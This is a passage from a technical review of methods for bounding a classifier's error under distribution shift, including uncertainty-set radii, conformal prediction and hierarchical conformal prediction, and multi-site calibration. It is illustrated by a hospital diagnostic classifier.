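Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, avoid the slope by counting errors directly. They work with whole-number and categorical data, such as survey answers that change when someone rewords the question. Their uncertainty set contains every altered dataset for which the total cost of the alterations stays within a budget. They look for the decision tree that makes the fewest errors on the worst of these datasets. In their tests, this raised worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% compared with an ordinary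 tree. The method works partly because answers change in whole steps, so no case can lie arbitrarily close to the point where the tree's prediction flips.

In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a set that allows both kinds of change. In a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, every case may move a distance of up to η, and a share ρ of cases may also move anywhere. This is a total variation ball when η = 0 and, when ρ = 0, a strict kind of Wasserstein ball that limits how far each case moves instead of the average distance.

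### Why general sets give such high bounds

In the earlier example, the error rate rose to 8% when emergencies increased from 20% to 50% of cases. The table shows the worst case for uncertainty sets of different shapes, each just large enough to include this shift.

| Set | Size needed to include 50% emergencies | Worst-case error | Can it contain unseen inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the share of emergencies only | 30 percentage points | 8% | No |
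| Any subgroup | At least 40% of cases | 12.5% | No |
| Chi-squared | 0.56 | 21.3% | No |
| KL | 0.22 | 24.9% | No |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 35% | Yes |

Every set except the first would lead the hospital to reject the classifier. Those sets include the change in departments, but also many other changes of the same size, including some that concentrate on the patients the classifier gets wrong. A distance measures how much a distribution has changed, but not whether any real process could change it that way.

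Researchers usually limit the uncertainty set to changes that the user specifies. In the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, the user chooses variables Z whose distribution must stay fixed and variables W whose distribution may change for given values of Z. The remaining variables, V, depend on W and Z as they did in the historical data. The historical distribution is P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z), and only the middle factor may change. To study a change in how often doctors order a blood test, for example, the user puts the test order in W and the patients' age and disease in Z, so that doctors' ordering habits vary while the mix of patients stays the same. When the researchers instead let all the inputs of a real diagnostic model shift, the worst case had a very different mix of ages, which is unrelated to test ordering.

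One evaluation of the method used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, the rate was 23%. The worst subgroup containing 39% of the first hospital's patients also had a 23% ordering rate. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst-case estimate for that subgroup and within its 95% confidence interval.

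This is encouraging because the estimate used no outcomes from the second hospital. But the researchers needed that hospital's test-ordering rate to choose the 39%, and a single pair of similar hospitals is weak evidence about others.

Naming the variable that changes may not be enough, because the size and direction of the change also matter. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) simulates a clinic that tests 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the uncertainty set contains every subgroup with a share below 27%, chosen separately among the healthy and the sick, the worst case is a clinic that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, which no real clinic is likely to do.

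Thams and colleagues instead describe each change by a few parameters. In this example, they add a number δ to the log-odds of testing, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a patient is tested. If δ is the same for everyone and lies between −2 and 2, testing can rise to at most 73% of healthy patients and 95% of sick patients. Users can also give sick and healthy patients separate values of δ and limit how much these differ.

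They applied the method to a classifier that labels the gender of computer-generated faces, using 31 parameters for the frequencies of features such as baldness and lipstick. Accuracy was 91.2% before any shift and averaged 87.4% under the worst shifts that the method found within a modest limit on shift size. Quadrupling this limit increased the average drop from about 4 percentage points to 23.

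Searching for the worst shift also introduced error. The researchers approximated the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters, which a computer can maximise quickly, and compared this with a direct search that reweighted the past cases. The direct search found milder shifts, under which the model's true accuracy averaged 88.9%, but this was estimated at 82.1%. A search over many possible shifts tends to find those whose estimated loss is high by chance. The result is therefore an estimate of the worst case, and developers should check it on separate data before calling it a bound.

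Singh and colleagues limit the uncertainty set to changes in named variables, such as patients' ages, that stay within a given distance of the historical distribution. They argue that methods based on causal knowledge specify realistic changes but often don't limit their size, while methods based on distance limit the size but allow unrealistic changes. For the diagnostic classifier, this would mean letting only the share of emergencies change and limiting it to 50%.

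The lower bounds cover only the named shifts, and a hospital can also change in ways that nobody named. Thams and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. The distributions in their sets also have exactly the same support as the historical distribution. Subbaswamy and colleagues say their own method has the same limit, and give the example of a model tested only in an emergency department and then used in an intensive care unit.

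The developers could add children to a named-change set by hand, but they would also have to supply limits on the share of children and the error rate for children.

### Sampling error and shift need separate radii

A radius that allows for sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, but one that allows for shift does not, so Long and colleagues keep the two apart. They consider scores between known limits, where the probability density is at least m everywhere. With K past scores and a chance β of being wrong, a sufficient radius for sampling error is

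(1/m) × √(ln(2/β) / 2K).

For m = 1 and 95% confidence, this radius is 0.136 with 100 scores, 0.014 with 10,000 and 0.0014 with a million. A second radius, η, which does not depend on K, is added to cover shift as well.

Much of the work on choosing uncertainty sets from data concerns only sampling error. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2018), build sets of the distributions that a statistical hypothesis test would not reject given the recorded data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a Wasserstein ball around the recorded data, large enough to contain the true distribution at a chosen level of confidence. In both cases the true distribution is the one that produced the data, so the set makes no allowance for distribution shift.

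Even the sampling radius can be hard to justify. According to Long and colleagues, the formulas for it depend on constants such as m that practitioners can rarely compute, so they tune the radius by trial. A radius tuned this way may work well, but the guarantee for the true distribution no longer follows.

The scenario approach avoids these constants. It treats each past case as a scenario and chooses the best solution that works for all of them. Suppose the developers measure five properties of each of 999 scans, such as brightness and contrast, and record the lowest and highest value of each property. These ten numbers define the smallest box that contains every past scan. If the next scan is exchangeable with the others, the chance that it falls beyond a given limit is at most 1 in 1,000. With ten limits, the chance that it falls outside the box is at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

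The general result covers any convex optimisation problem, in which a mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. If the solution has d adjustable numbers and has to satisfy N randomly sampled constraints, the chance that it fails on the next one is at most

d/(N + 1),

averaged over possible samples. With d = 10 and N = 10,000, this is about 0.1%. The approach can also give a confidence level for the sample actually drawn. For a single limit, such as the highest error score seen so far, being 95% confident that it covers 99% of future cases takes 299 past cases, and covering 99.9% takes 2,995. Long and colleagues obtain the same sample sizes from conformal prediction, and they describe earlier work by O'Sullivan and co-workers showing that ranking scores is a scenario problem with one adjustable number.

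The scenario bound holds for almost any distribution, but only if the next case comes from the same distribution as the past cases. Every child's scan could fall outside the box without contradicting the 1% figure.

### A test with turning cars

Long and colleagues tested what happens when a condition is missing from the calibration data. They used 49,787 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by self-driving cars in Boston and Singapore. A simple model used 2 seconds of each trajectory to predict the vehicle's position 6 seconds later, assuming constant speed and direction. The error score was the distance between the predicted and true positions. They then drew a circle around each predicted position, meant to contain the true position 90% of the time.

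The distance that covered 90% of errors was almost the same in both cities, at 23.9 metres in Boston and 23.7 metres in Singapore, because the model's error depends on how vehicles move and hardly at all on where they are. When the researchers calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning vehicles, that distance rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres.

The table shows the average results of 1,000 trials, each with 1,000 calibration cases. The shift allowance is how much the researchers assumed the scores could change.

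| Method | Assumed shift allowance | Coverage on turns | Radius of circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split conformal | None | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| Conformal with Wasserstein allowance | Errors change by up to 8 m | 91.8% | 31.1 m |
| Conformal with Lévy–Prokhorov allowance | Up to 5 m, plus any change in 5% of cases | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
| The same, with an added margin for the calibration sample | Up to 5 m, plus any change in 5% of cases | 96.9% | 36.7 m |

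Without an allowance for shift, about a third of turning vehicles ended up outside circles meant to miss one in ten. The allowances restored coverage but made the circles roughly 50% to 80% wider. The circles could cover turning vehicles because the uncertainty set describes the distribution of error scores instead of inputs, so a turning car may be unlike anything in the calibration data and still have an error score within the assumed range.

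The 8-metre allowance was too small. At the 90% level, errors on turns were 9.5 metres larger than on straight roads, so the real shift lay outside the assumed set and the guarantee did not apply. Coverage still exceeded 90% because the method also added about 2.8 metres for sampling error. That margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. With unlimited data on straight driving, the radius would approach 20.2 + 8 = 28.2 metres and coverage on turns would fall below 90%, which would expose the mistaken assumption.

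The same researchers also tested allowances on photographs with increasing levels of artificial noise, blur and fog. They set the Lévy–Prokhorov allowance so that one of the methods reached 90% coverage at the mildest level of corruption, which required looking at corrupted images. Their strongest conformal method kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels, but every method got worse as the corruption increased. Plain conformal prediction fell from 87% coverage under the mildest noise to 50% under the strongest. An allowance that is large enough for a mild shift can be too small for a stronger shift of the same kind. Long and colleagues leave open how to estimate the allowance from data and account for the error in that estimate.

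## Setting the size of the uncertainty set from past shifts

An uncertainty set covers the 21st hospital only if its radius is at least as large as the real shift, and nobody can measure that shift before labelling some of the hospital's cases. Long and colleagues suggest basing the allowance for shift on prior knowledge or extra validation data, or trying a range of values to see how the bound changes. The developers of the diagnostic classifier have only the record from 20 hospitals, but they can use it to measure how much the classifier's performance varies among groups of patients, or how much the hospitals differ from one another. They can also calculate the smallest shift that could break the 10% limit and judge whether a shift that large is plausible.

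### Variation within the past data

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from variation within past data. They see no reason to expect future data to differ from past data by less than parts of the past data differ from the whole. If prediction sets reach 95% coverage in every sizeable part of the past data, they will also reach it in any deployment that mixes those parts in new proportions.

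For 95% coverage, their main procedure goes like this:

1. Describe each past case by numerical features and pick a random direction, meaning a weighted combination of the features, such as age and image brightness. Repeat this for many directions (5,000 in one of their experiments).
2. Line the cases up along each direction and consider every unbroken slice that contains at least a chosen share δ of them (a third in that experiment).
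3. For a given threshold on the error score, find the slice where the prediction sets contain the true outcome least often.
4. Raise the threshold until even the worst slice has 95% coverage, in all but a few of the directions.
5. Find the percentile of this threshold among all past error scores, and convert it into a radius.

The conversion uses what Cauchois and colleagues call the worst-case quantile. To keep coverage at τ under every shift with a chi-squared distance of up to ρ, the threshold has to cover a share β of past cases, where

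β − √(ρ × β(1 − β)) = τ.

This is the earlier chi-squared formula, applied to the cases that the prediction sets miss. With τ = 95% and ρ = 0.1, β is 98.65%, so the 98.65th percentile of past scores replaces the 95th. The sets then miss 1.35% of past cases, and the worst shift of that size raises this to 5%. (The paper prints the formula with 2ρ in place of ρ, which fits a chi-squared distance defined with a factor of one half.)

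Step 5 solves the same equation for the radius:

ρ = (β − τ)² / (β(1 − β)).

If covering the worst slices takes the 98th percentile of past scores, for example, the radius is 0.046.

The choice of δ limits this radius before anyone looks at the data. Suppose the worst slice holds a third of all cases and its coverage is exactly 95%. The sets miss 5% of that slice, which is at least 1.67% of all cases, so β cannot exceed 98.33% and the radius cannot exceed 0.068. If slices can be as small as a fifth of the data, the limit rises to 0.16. The data determine how far below the limit the radius is, but someone has to choose δ by judgement.

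A faster version of the procedure looks for a single bad direction. It uses half of the data to fit a linear regression of the error scores on the features, and takes the direction in which the scores rise most. It then uses the other half to set the threshold. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this finds the worst direction under strong assumptions, including that the same direction is worst at every threshold.

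They tested these methods on Recht and co-workers' new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Standard conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more in both cases, regardless of how the researchers chose the directions, and were not much larger. This is encouraging because the new test sets were not slices of the old ones, so the method helped against a shift it wasn't designed for. But the new test sets were deliberately built to resemble the old ones, which isn't true of data from a new hospital.

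In another test, Cauchois and colleagues applied artificial shifts of various strengths to nine regression datasets and fixed the radius at 0.01, roughly the median size of those shifts. On five datasets where standard intervals had fallen short of the target coverage, average coverage rose above it. One of these five had a shift of 3.65, hundreds of times the assumed radius. That shift evidently changed the inputs a great deal without making the predictions much worse, so coverage can hold even when the actual shift exceeds the radius.

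The slices change only the mix of inputs and keep the relation between input and outcome fixed. The resulting set also allows for conditional shift, because it contains every distribution of error scores within the radius. But its size depends entirely on differences among past patients, and if the records cover only adults, none of the slices include children.

### Variation between past sites

The slices also don't account for which hospital each case came from, although the 21st hospital will probably differ from the others in the ways that hospitals differ from one another. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined differences between sites in two large replication projects in the social sciences. The data cover 680 studies, in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the sites followed the same protocol as closely as they could.

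The researchers took the sites in pairs and predicted the second site's result using all the data from the first site, but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the second. They then compared the prediction with the actual result. Even after adjusting for these characteristics, intervals that should have contained 95% of the results contained fewer, and sometimes fewer than intervals that ignored shift altogether. The sites therefore also differed by a conditional shift, which the characteristics did not explain.

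To compare the two kinds of shift, Jin and colleagues measured both in standard deviations. Let φ be the quantity whose average is of interest. In most of the studies this average is the effect of an experimental treatment, but for the classifier φ would be the loss, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Let φ_P(X) be the average of φ at the first site, P, among people with characteristics X. The conditional shift at the second site, Q, is

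|E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)]| / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)).

This is the gap between the second site's actual average and the average that its mix of people would predict. For L characteristics X₁, …, X_L, the covariate shift is

√( (1/L) × Σ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ) ),

a typical difference between the two sites' average characteristics. The developers can calculate the covariate shift without any outcomes from the new site, but not the conditional shift.

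In both projects, the covariate shift was usually larger than the conditional shift. The two also tended to rise together, and both were larger, for example, between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. The standardisation matters because other measures that Jin and colleagues tried either did not show the pattern or gave much wider intervals.

Suppose the classifier's developers compare four characteristics and find that the 21st hospital's averages differ from the record by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. The covariate shift is then 0.19. With a 5% error rate, the loss has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218, so a conditional shift of 0.19 standard deviations changes the error rate by about 4.2 percentage points. If the error rate predicted from the mix of patients alone is 5.3%, the upper limit is 9.5%, and the hospital could accept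 the classifier.

Jin and colleagues tested intervals that assume the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift. For most hypotheses, the intervals contained the second site's result in at least 95% of pairs. Intervals based on the worst case within a KL radius also reached 95% but were much wider, even though the researchers set the radius from data. When results for other hypotheses were available from the same sites, the researchers could estimate the ratio of conditional to covariate shift instead of assuming it was at most 1. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were almost as short as those calculated with the true ratio.

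### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small random changes cause the shift. The model divides all possible patients into many small groups that are equally common in the historical distribution. At the new site, each group is randomly somewhat more or less common, independently of the others. Because a group is defined by outcomes as well as inputs (one might be older patients with severe symptoms who recover well), the shift affects both.

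If W is the random weight of a group and J is the number of groups, the strength of the shift is δ² = Var(W)/J (this δ has nothing to do with the share of cases in a slice). With n_P cases from the old site and n_Q from the new one, the difference between the two sites' averages of any quantity f is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

(1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ²) × Var(f).

The first two terms, which are ordinary sampling error, shrink as data accumulate, but δ² does not. The same δ² applies to every quantity, so developers can estimate it from patients' characteristics and then use it for the error rate, which they haven't observed at the new site.

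A random shift does much less damage than a worst-case shift of the same size. Suppose there are 100 groups, and their weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The chi-squared distance is about 0.25, and the worst distribution at that distance has an error rate of 15.9%. That distribution raises the weight of exactly those patients whom the classifier gets wrong. If the weights are independent, most of the changes cancel out. The error rate has a standard deviation of only 0.05 × 21.8, or 1.1 percentage points, and it stays below 6.8% at 95% of such hospitals.

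Under this model, the limit of 9.5% in the earlier example is too low. The model predicts a smaller conditional shift in the replication projects because researchers assigned the treatments at random, so the variation in φ that comes from assignment is the same at every site. A classifier's errors have no such stable part, so the model predicts conditional and covariate shifts of similar size. With four uncorrelated characteristics, the conditional shift would exceed the covariate shift about 37% of the time, and half of those shifts would raise the error rate. To be 95% confident of the upper limit, the hospital would have to multiply the covariate shift by 2.13. This raises the limit to 14.3%, and the hospital would then have to reject the classifier. Comparing more characteristics would reduce the multiplier, but not below about 1.64.

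Developers can partly check the model against data. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) does so with five years of daily sales of 50 items at 10 stores. The researchers compared one store with each of the others on several uncorrelated combinations of the recorded variables, and divided each difference by the size expected from sampling error alone. Without any shift, these ratios would follow a standard normal distribution. They looked normal but had a wider spread, as expected under the model. The developers could run the same check on pairs of the 20 hospitals. One or two very large differences among many small ones would suggest a systematic cause, such as a hospital that specialises in older patients.

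Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, add systematic causes to the model. The probability of each kind of case at the new site is its old probability multiplied by a fixed factor, which depends on recorded characteristics such as age, and a random factor. They correct for the fixed factor by reweighting and treat the random one as extra uncertainty. On three real datasets with many sites, this method gave smaller errors than reweighting alone, and better coverage where reweighting alone had fallen short. However, it doesn't cover new kinds of inputs, because an input whose old probability was zero still has probability zero after the multiplication.

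Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like replication projects, where everyone tries to keep conditions the same and differences arise by accident. As an example outside that scope, they give a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people. Moving from adult patients to children is the same kind of change. How sites are selected also matters. One of the two projects invited laboratories where the organisers expected the original findings to hold, which made small shifts likely. If the 20 hospitals all volunteered for a research project and the 21st did not, the differences among the 20 may understate how different the 21st will be.

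### Working backwards from the limit

The developers can avoid estimating a radius by asking how large a shift the hospital could tolerate. For a system with error rate p and a limit of q, the break-even chi-squared radius is

(q − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

With 5% and 10%, this gives the earlier figure of 0.053. Replacing the 5% historical error rate with 6.2%, the upper bound that allows for sampling error, reduces the break-even radius by more than half, to 0.025.

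The next step is to judge whether the real shift could be that large. This is hard to do from a number like 0.053, so it helps to translate it into a familiar change. If only the share of emergencies changes, a rise from 20% to about 29% produces a chi-squared distance of 0.053. Hospitals can easily differ by that much, and they also differ in many other ways, so it is hard to argue that the 21st hospital lies within the radius.

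But a shift can exceed the radius without making the classifier fail. The shift to 50% emergencies has a distance of 0.56, more than ten times the break-even radius, but raises the error rate only to 8%.

Working backwards is more useful for changes that someone has named. The 21st hospital can compare its share of emergencies with the 70% at which the error rate reaches 10%. For children, the calculation has two unknowns, their share of patients and the error rate among them. The tolerable error rate among children is 55% if they make up 10% of patients, and 30% if they make up 20%. A paediatric radiologist could at least say whether those rates are believable, which nobody could do for a chi-squared radius.

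Robust satisficing builds the same reversal into the choice of a model or decision. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare it with distributionally robust optimisation, which needs a radius. In robust satisficing, the user chooses a baseline loss, τ, and the method looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance of Q from the historical data)

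for every distribution Q. If τ is 0.06 and k is 0.8, for example, the loss stays below 0.10 for every shift smaller than 0.05. The user doesn't have to say in advance how far the distribution will move, but still has to decide whether a shift of 0.05 is likely.

Li, Mao and colleagues find that robust optimisation has the advantage when the size of the shift is known but not its direction, because the radius of the uncertainty set can be set to that size. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the user has badly underestimated the size. They give the example of a company that knows demand will rise but not by how much. They see no principled way to set either the radius or the baseline loss when there is no information about the shift beyond the training data.

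### Calibrating the radius on held-out data

Several other methods from 2026 set the radius using held-out data. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) adjusts it until the solution reaches a chosen level of coverage, since a small radius may protect too little and a large one may be too cautious. How well a radius fitted to held-out data suits the deployment distribution depends on where those data came from.

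*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) corrects the position and shape of the uncertainty set before choosing its size. The method starts with a model that forecasts a probability distribution, such as one for the number of power outages after a storm, and checks where the actual outcomes fell in it. If 20% of outcomes were above the model's 90th percentile, the model understates the chance of high values, so the method shifts the uncertainty set upwards. A set with a smaller radius can then contain the true distribution. In tests on simulated data and on power outages, this led to better decisions than standard sets did. But the proof that the radius is large enough assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution. The method therefore corrects the model's mistakes about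 the population those cases came from, and the model may make different mistakes about a new population.

In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) used a neural network to set a new calibrated radius each day for a portfolio of 20 American shares. Guo trained and tuned the system on older data, aiming for the radius to exceed the next day's forecast error 90% of the time. It did so on only 75.5% of the 515 later trading days in the test.

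Guo attributes this shortfall to the method's design, which trades some coverage for better investment decisions and a smaller radius. That may be part of the explanation, but coverage stayed near 75% when Guo removed either the penalty on large radii or the final round of training on investment results. The market may also have changed after the calibration period, and the published results do not show which cause mattered more. Guo suggests a further conformal adjustment for users who need strict coverage, but this would restore 90% coverage only if later days were exchangeable with the days used for the adjustment.

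### Whether a past radius can guarantee anything

The main objection to all of these estimates is that a radius learned from past shifts is a forecast, and it may be too small for future ones. Even if the 20 hospitals differ from one another by at most 0.05 on some measure, the 21st could differ by 0.5.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, their procedure comes close to the promised coverage in nearly all the slices of the historical distribution that it considers. They also prove that coverage holds in deployment, apart from a small sampling error, if the real shift is no larger than the radius. They do not prove that the deployment shift is no larger than the differences between past slices, so this has to be assumed.

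A radius that is too small can still give useful protection. Cauchois and colleagues prove a lower limit on coverage for a real shift of any finite size. The table shows this limit for prediction sets built for 95% coverage with a radius of 0.1, ignoring sampling error.

| Real chi-squared shift | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.0% |
| 0.2 | 93.5% |
| 0.56 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 87.1% |

A shift more than five times larger than expected therefore lowers coverage by at most five percentage points. This is an advantage over a bound that gives no guarantee once its assumption fails. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the hospital still needs to know the actual shift to tell which row applies. The limit also no longer holds if the new cases produce error scores that never occurred in the past, because the chi-squared distance is then infinite.

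A forecast can also come with its own confidence level. Under the random-shift model, the developers can say that the error rate will stay below a certain figure at 95% of new hospitals. This guarantee is valid only if the 21st hospital differs from the first 20 through the same kind of random variation that made those 20 differ from each other.

That assumption can fail without any sign of it in the covariate measure. Suppose the patients in the record are all adults, with an average age of 58 and a standard deviation of 20 years, and 10% of the 21st hospital's patients are children with an average age of 8. If its adults are like those in the record, the average age of its patients is 53, which differs from the record by a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference would be the same for a hospital whose patients were all adults but five years younger on average. Both hospitals would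 therefore get the same estimated allowance for conditional shift, although the record contains no evidence about children.

The objection therefore rules out any claim that a radius estimated from past shifts is large enough for every future shift, but not a conditional claim such as "the error rate is at most 8% if emergencies make up no more than half of cases and the error rate within each department stays the same". Past shifts can help the hospital judge how likely that condition is to hold. It can check the share of emergencies from its admission records before using the classifier, but checking the error rates within departments requires labelled cases.

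## Counting sites and periods instead of cases

For a claim about a new hospital, the record of 10,000 cases contains only 20 observations, one per hospital. Suppose the true error rate varies from hospital to hospital, with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The 10,000 cases are enough to estimate the average quite precisely, but a new hospital's error rate will typically differ from it by one or two percentage points.

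### The rank of a new hospital

The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction also applies to whole hospitals instead of individual cases. Suppose the 20 past hospitals and the new one are exchangeable, and each supplies 500 labelled cases. Each hospital is then equally likely to have the highest observed error rate, so the chance that the new hospital's rate exceeds all 20 past rates is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the highest past rate is 8%, the developers can say with about 95% confidence that the new hospital's error rate on 500 cases will be no more than 8%.

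With m past sites, the chance that a new site's error rate exceeds the highest past rate is at most 1/(m + 1). A 95% claim therefore requires 19 sites, a 99% claim 99 and a 99.9% claim 999, however many cases each site supplies. With 20 sites, using the second-highest past rate as the limit gives a tighter limit on error but doubles the maximum chance of exceeding it, from 1/21 to 2/21, or 9.5%.

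The developers also need to have kept all 20 hospitals out of the training data. If they trained the classifier on other patients from those hospitals, it may do better there than at a hospital it wasn't trained on.

This argument makes no assumption about which inputs can occur, so the bound can hold even if the new hospital has equipment or patients that are absent from the record. If one of the 21 hospitals has a scanner that ruins the classifier's performance, the chance that it is the new one is 1 in 21. But this requires that nobody has a reason to expect such a problem at the new hospital in particular. If we know that the new hospital treats children and the other 20 don't, the hospitals are not exchangeable.

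The 4.8% is also an average over the sets of 20 hospitals the developers might have drawn. If they happened to draw 20 easy ones, many other hospitals will exceed the highest rate in the record. If hospitals are independent draws from one population, the developers can be 95% confident that at most 14% of hospitals would exceed it, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Reducing the 14% to 1% requires 299 hospitals, the same as the number of cases the scenario approach requires.

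### Sampling noise within each hospital

So far the bound limits the error rate that the new hospital would observe on 500 cases, but the hospital's true error rate could be higher. Chance also affects the past rates. Even if every hospital had a true error rate of 5%, the highest of 20 observed rates would typically be close to 7%.

To bound the true rate, the developers can replace each hospital's observed rate with its 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit. Suppose the new hospital's true rate were higher than all 20 of these limits. If it then labelled 500 cases, its own upper limit would be above its true rate at least 95% of the time, and so would be the highest of the 21. But the new hospital has at most a 1 in 21 chance of having the highest limit, so the chance that its true rate exceeds all 20 past limits is at most (1/21)/0.95, or 5.0%.

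If the worst past hospital had 40 errors in 500 cases, its observed error rate is 8% and its upper limit is 10.3%. The 21st hospital would have to reject the classifier because that limit is above 10%, although no past hospital recorded a rate above 8%. The bound would stay below 10% only if the worst past hospital had at most 38 errors. With 5,000 cases per hospital and the same 8% rate at the worst one, the upper limit would fall to 8.7%, but the confidence level would still be about 95%.

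### Prediction sets for a new site

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, apply this way of counting to prediction sets. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, assumes that the sites are exchangeable with one another and that the cases within each site are exchangeable too. It works as follows:

1. Divide the sites, not the cases, into a training group and a calibration group. Call the number of calibration sites K.
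2. Give each calibration site a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among the error scores of its cases.
3. Put the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) at infinity, to represent the new site, whose scores are unknown.
4. Set the threshold at the lowest score where the accumulated weight reaches the target coverage.

Coverage for a case from the new site is then at least the target. If no two scores are equal, it exceeds the target by at most 2/(K + 1).

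If the developers trained the classifier on data from elsewhere, they can use all 20 hospitals for calibration. The threshold has to cover 0.9 × 21/20 = 94.5% of past scores for 90% coverage, and 99.75% for 95% coverage. A 96% target would require more than 100% of past scores, so the system would have to list every possible diagnosis for every patient.

One of the older methods that Lee and colleagues tested uses only one random case from each calibration group. In a simulation with 100 groups of five cases and a target of 80%, its intervals covered 80.5% of new cases and had an average width of 3.85. The hierarchical method, which used every case in the calibration groups, covered 81.3% with an average width of 3.84. The extra cases made the results more stable from trial to trial but hardly changed average coverage or width. Leaving out the weight at infinity was riskier, and coverage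 fell to 76.6% with 20 groups of two cases.

A 90% coverage guarantee for one new case may not be what a hospital needs, because the lists could be right for every patient at nine hospitals in ten and wrong for every patient at the tenth. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) calls this single-case guarantee hierarchical coverage and contrasts it with (α, δ)-coverage, which means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction sets cover at least a share 1 − α of the cases sampled at the new site. This is closer to what the 21st hospital needs, because it limits the share of errors among the hospital's patients.

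To provide (α, δ)-coverage, they first find the threshold that would have covered a share 1 − α of the cases at each calibration site. For 90% coverage and 500 cases, this is the 451st-smallest score. They then sort the K sites' thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − δ)(K + 1), rounded up. With 20 hospitals and δ = 5%, this is the 20th, which is the highest. With δ = 1%, it would be the 21st, so 20 hospitals are too few. They also propose a jackknife version, which trains one model for each site, leaving out that site's data. Every site can then be used for both training and calibration, but the intervals have to span the predictions of all the models.

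Duchi and colleagues predicted dopamine concentrations from electrode measurements. They built the intervals from five electrodes, with roughly 20,000 measurements each, and tested them on ten others. For any δ below 0.33, the interval covered every possible value, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. About 100,000 measurements therefore could not support a useful claim at more than 67% confidence. This matches the rank argument if two of the five electrodes are left for calibration, since 1/(2 + 1) is 0.33.

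In another experiment, a model identified animals in photographs from 219 automatic cameras, of which 50 were used to build the prediction sets and 169 to test them. With this many sites, splitting them gave smaller sets than the jackknife did, although the jackknife had given shorter intervals with five electrodes.

A few sites with unusually large errors can make the sets too large for every other site. Duchi and colleagues reduced this problem by using 20 or 30 labelled cases from each site, including the new one. They divided each site's scores by a measure of how large its errors were in those cases, set a threshold on the rescaled scores, and multiplied that threshold by the new site's measure. On average this made the sets smaller and kept the guarantee, but the method helped little when the target was close to 100%.

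In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) combine a few labelled cases from the new group with the older groups in another way. They temporarily give the new group the size of a randomly chosen past group and assign infinite scores to its missing cases. They use half of the new labelled cases to adjust the model's predictions to the group and the other half to help set the threshold. The table shows average interval widths for a 90% target with 20 past groups. The first row uses the original hierarchical method. The income data come from a US census survey of recent immigrants in California, grouped by area.

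| Labelled cases from the new group | Width, simulated data | Width, annual income | Coverage, annual income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | $531,277 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 27.5 | $315,773 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 21.2 | $247,714 | 96.3% |
| 20 | 13.6 | $174,906 | 93.8% |

The original method's income interval was half a million dollars wide, too wide to be of much use in estimating one person's income. The method used only ten groups for calibration, so a 90% target required it to cover 99% of their scores. At a 95% target on the simulated data, its intervals were infinite. Adding 20 local cases cut the width of the income interval by two-thirds, making it narrower than the $211,223 interval that Mallick and colleagues got from those 20 cases alone.

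The guarantee requires a group's size to be independent of its distribution. The developers meet this condition by taking 500 cases from every hospital. If they had taken every available case, large teaching hospitals with difficult patients could have violated it.

None of these methods guarantees coverage at one named hospital. Duchi and colleagues prove that, when the variety of possible sites is continuous, such a guarantee requires infinitely wide intervals most of the time. (The proof covers intervals whose width is the same for all cases at a site.)

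### If the new site is a mixture of known ones

A stronger assumption removes the need for many sites. If the 21st hospital's patients were a mixture of the patients at the other 20, its error rate would be a weighted average of the 20 true rates and could not exceed the highest of them. The developers would then have to allow only for sampling error in their estimates of those 20 rates.

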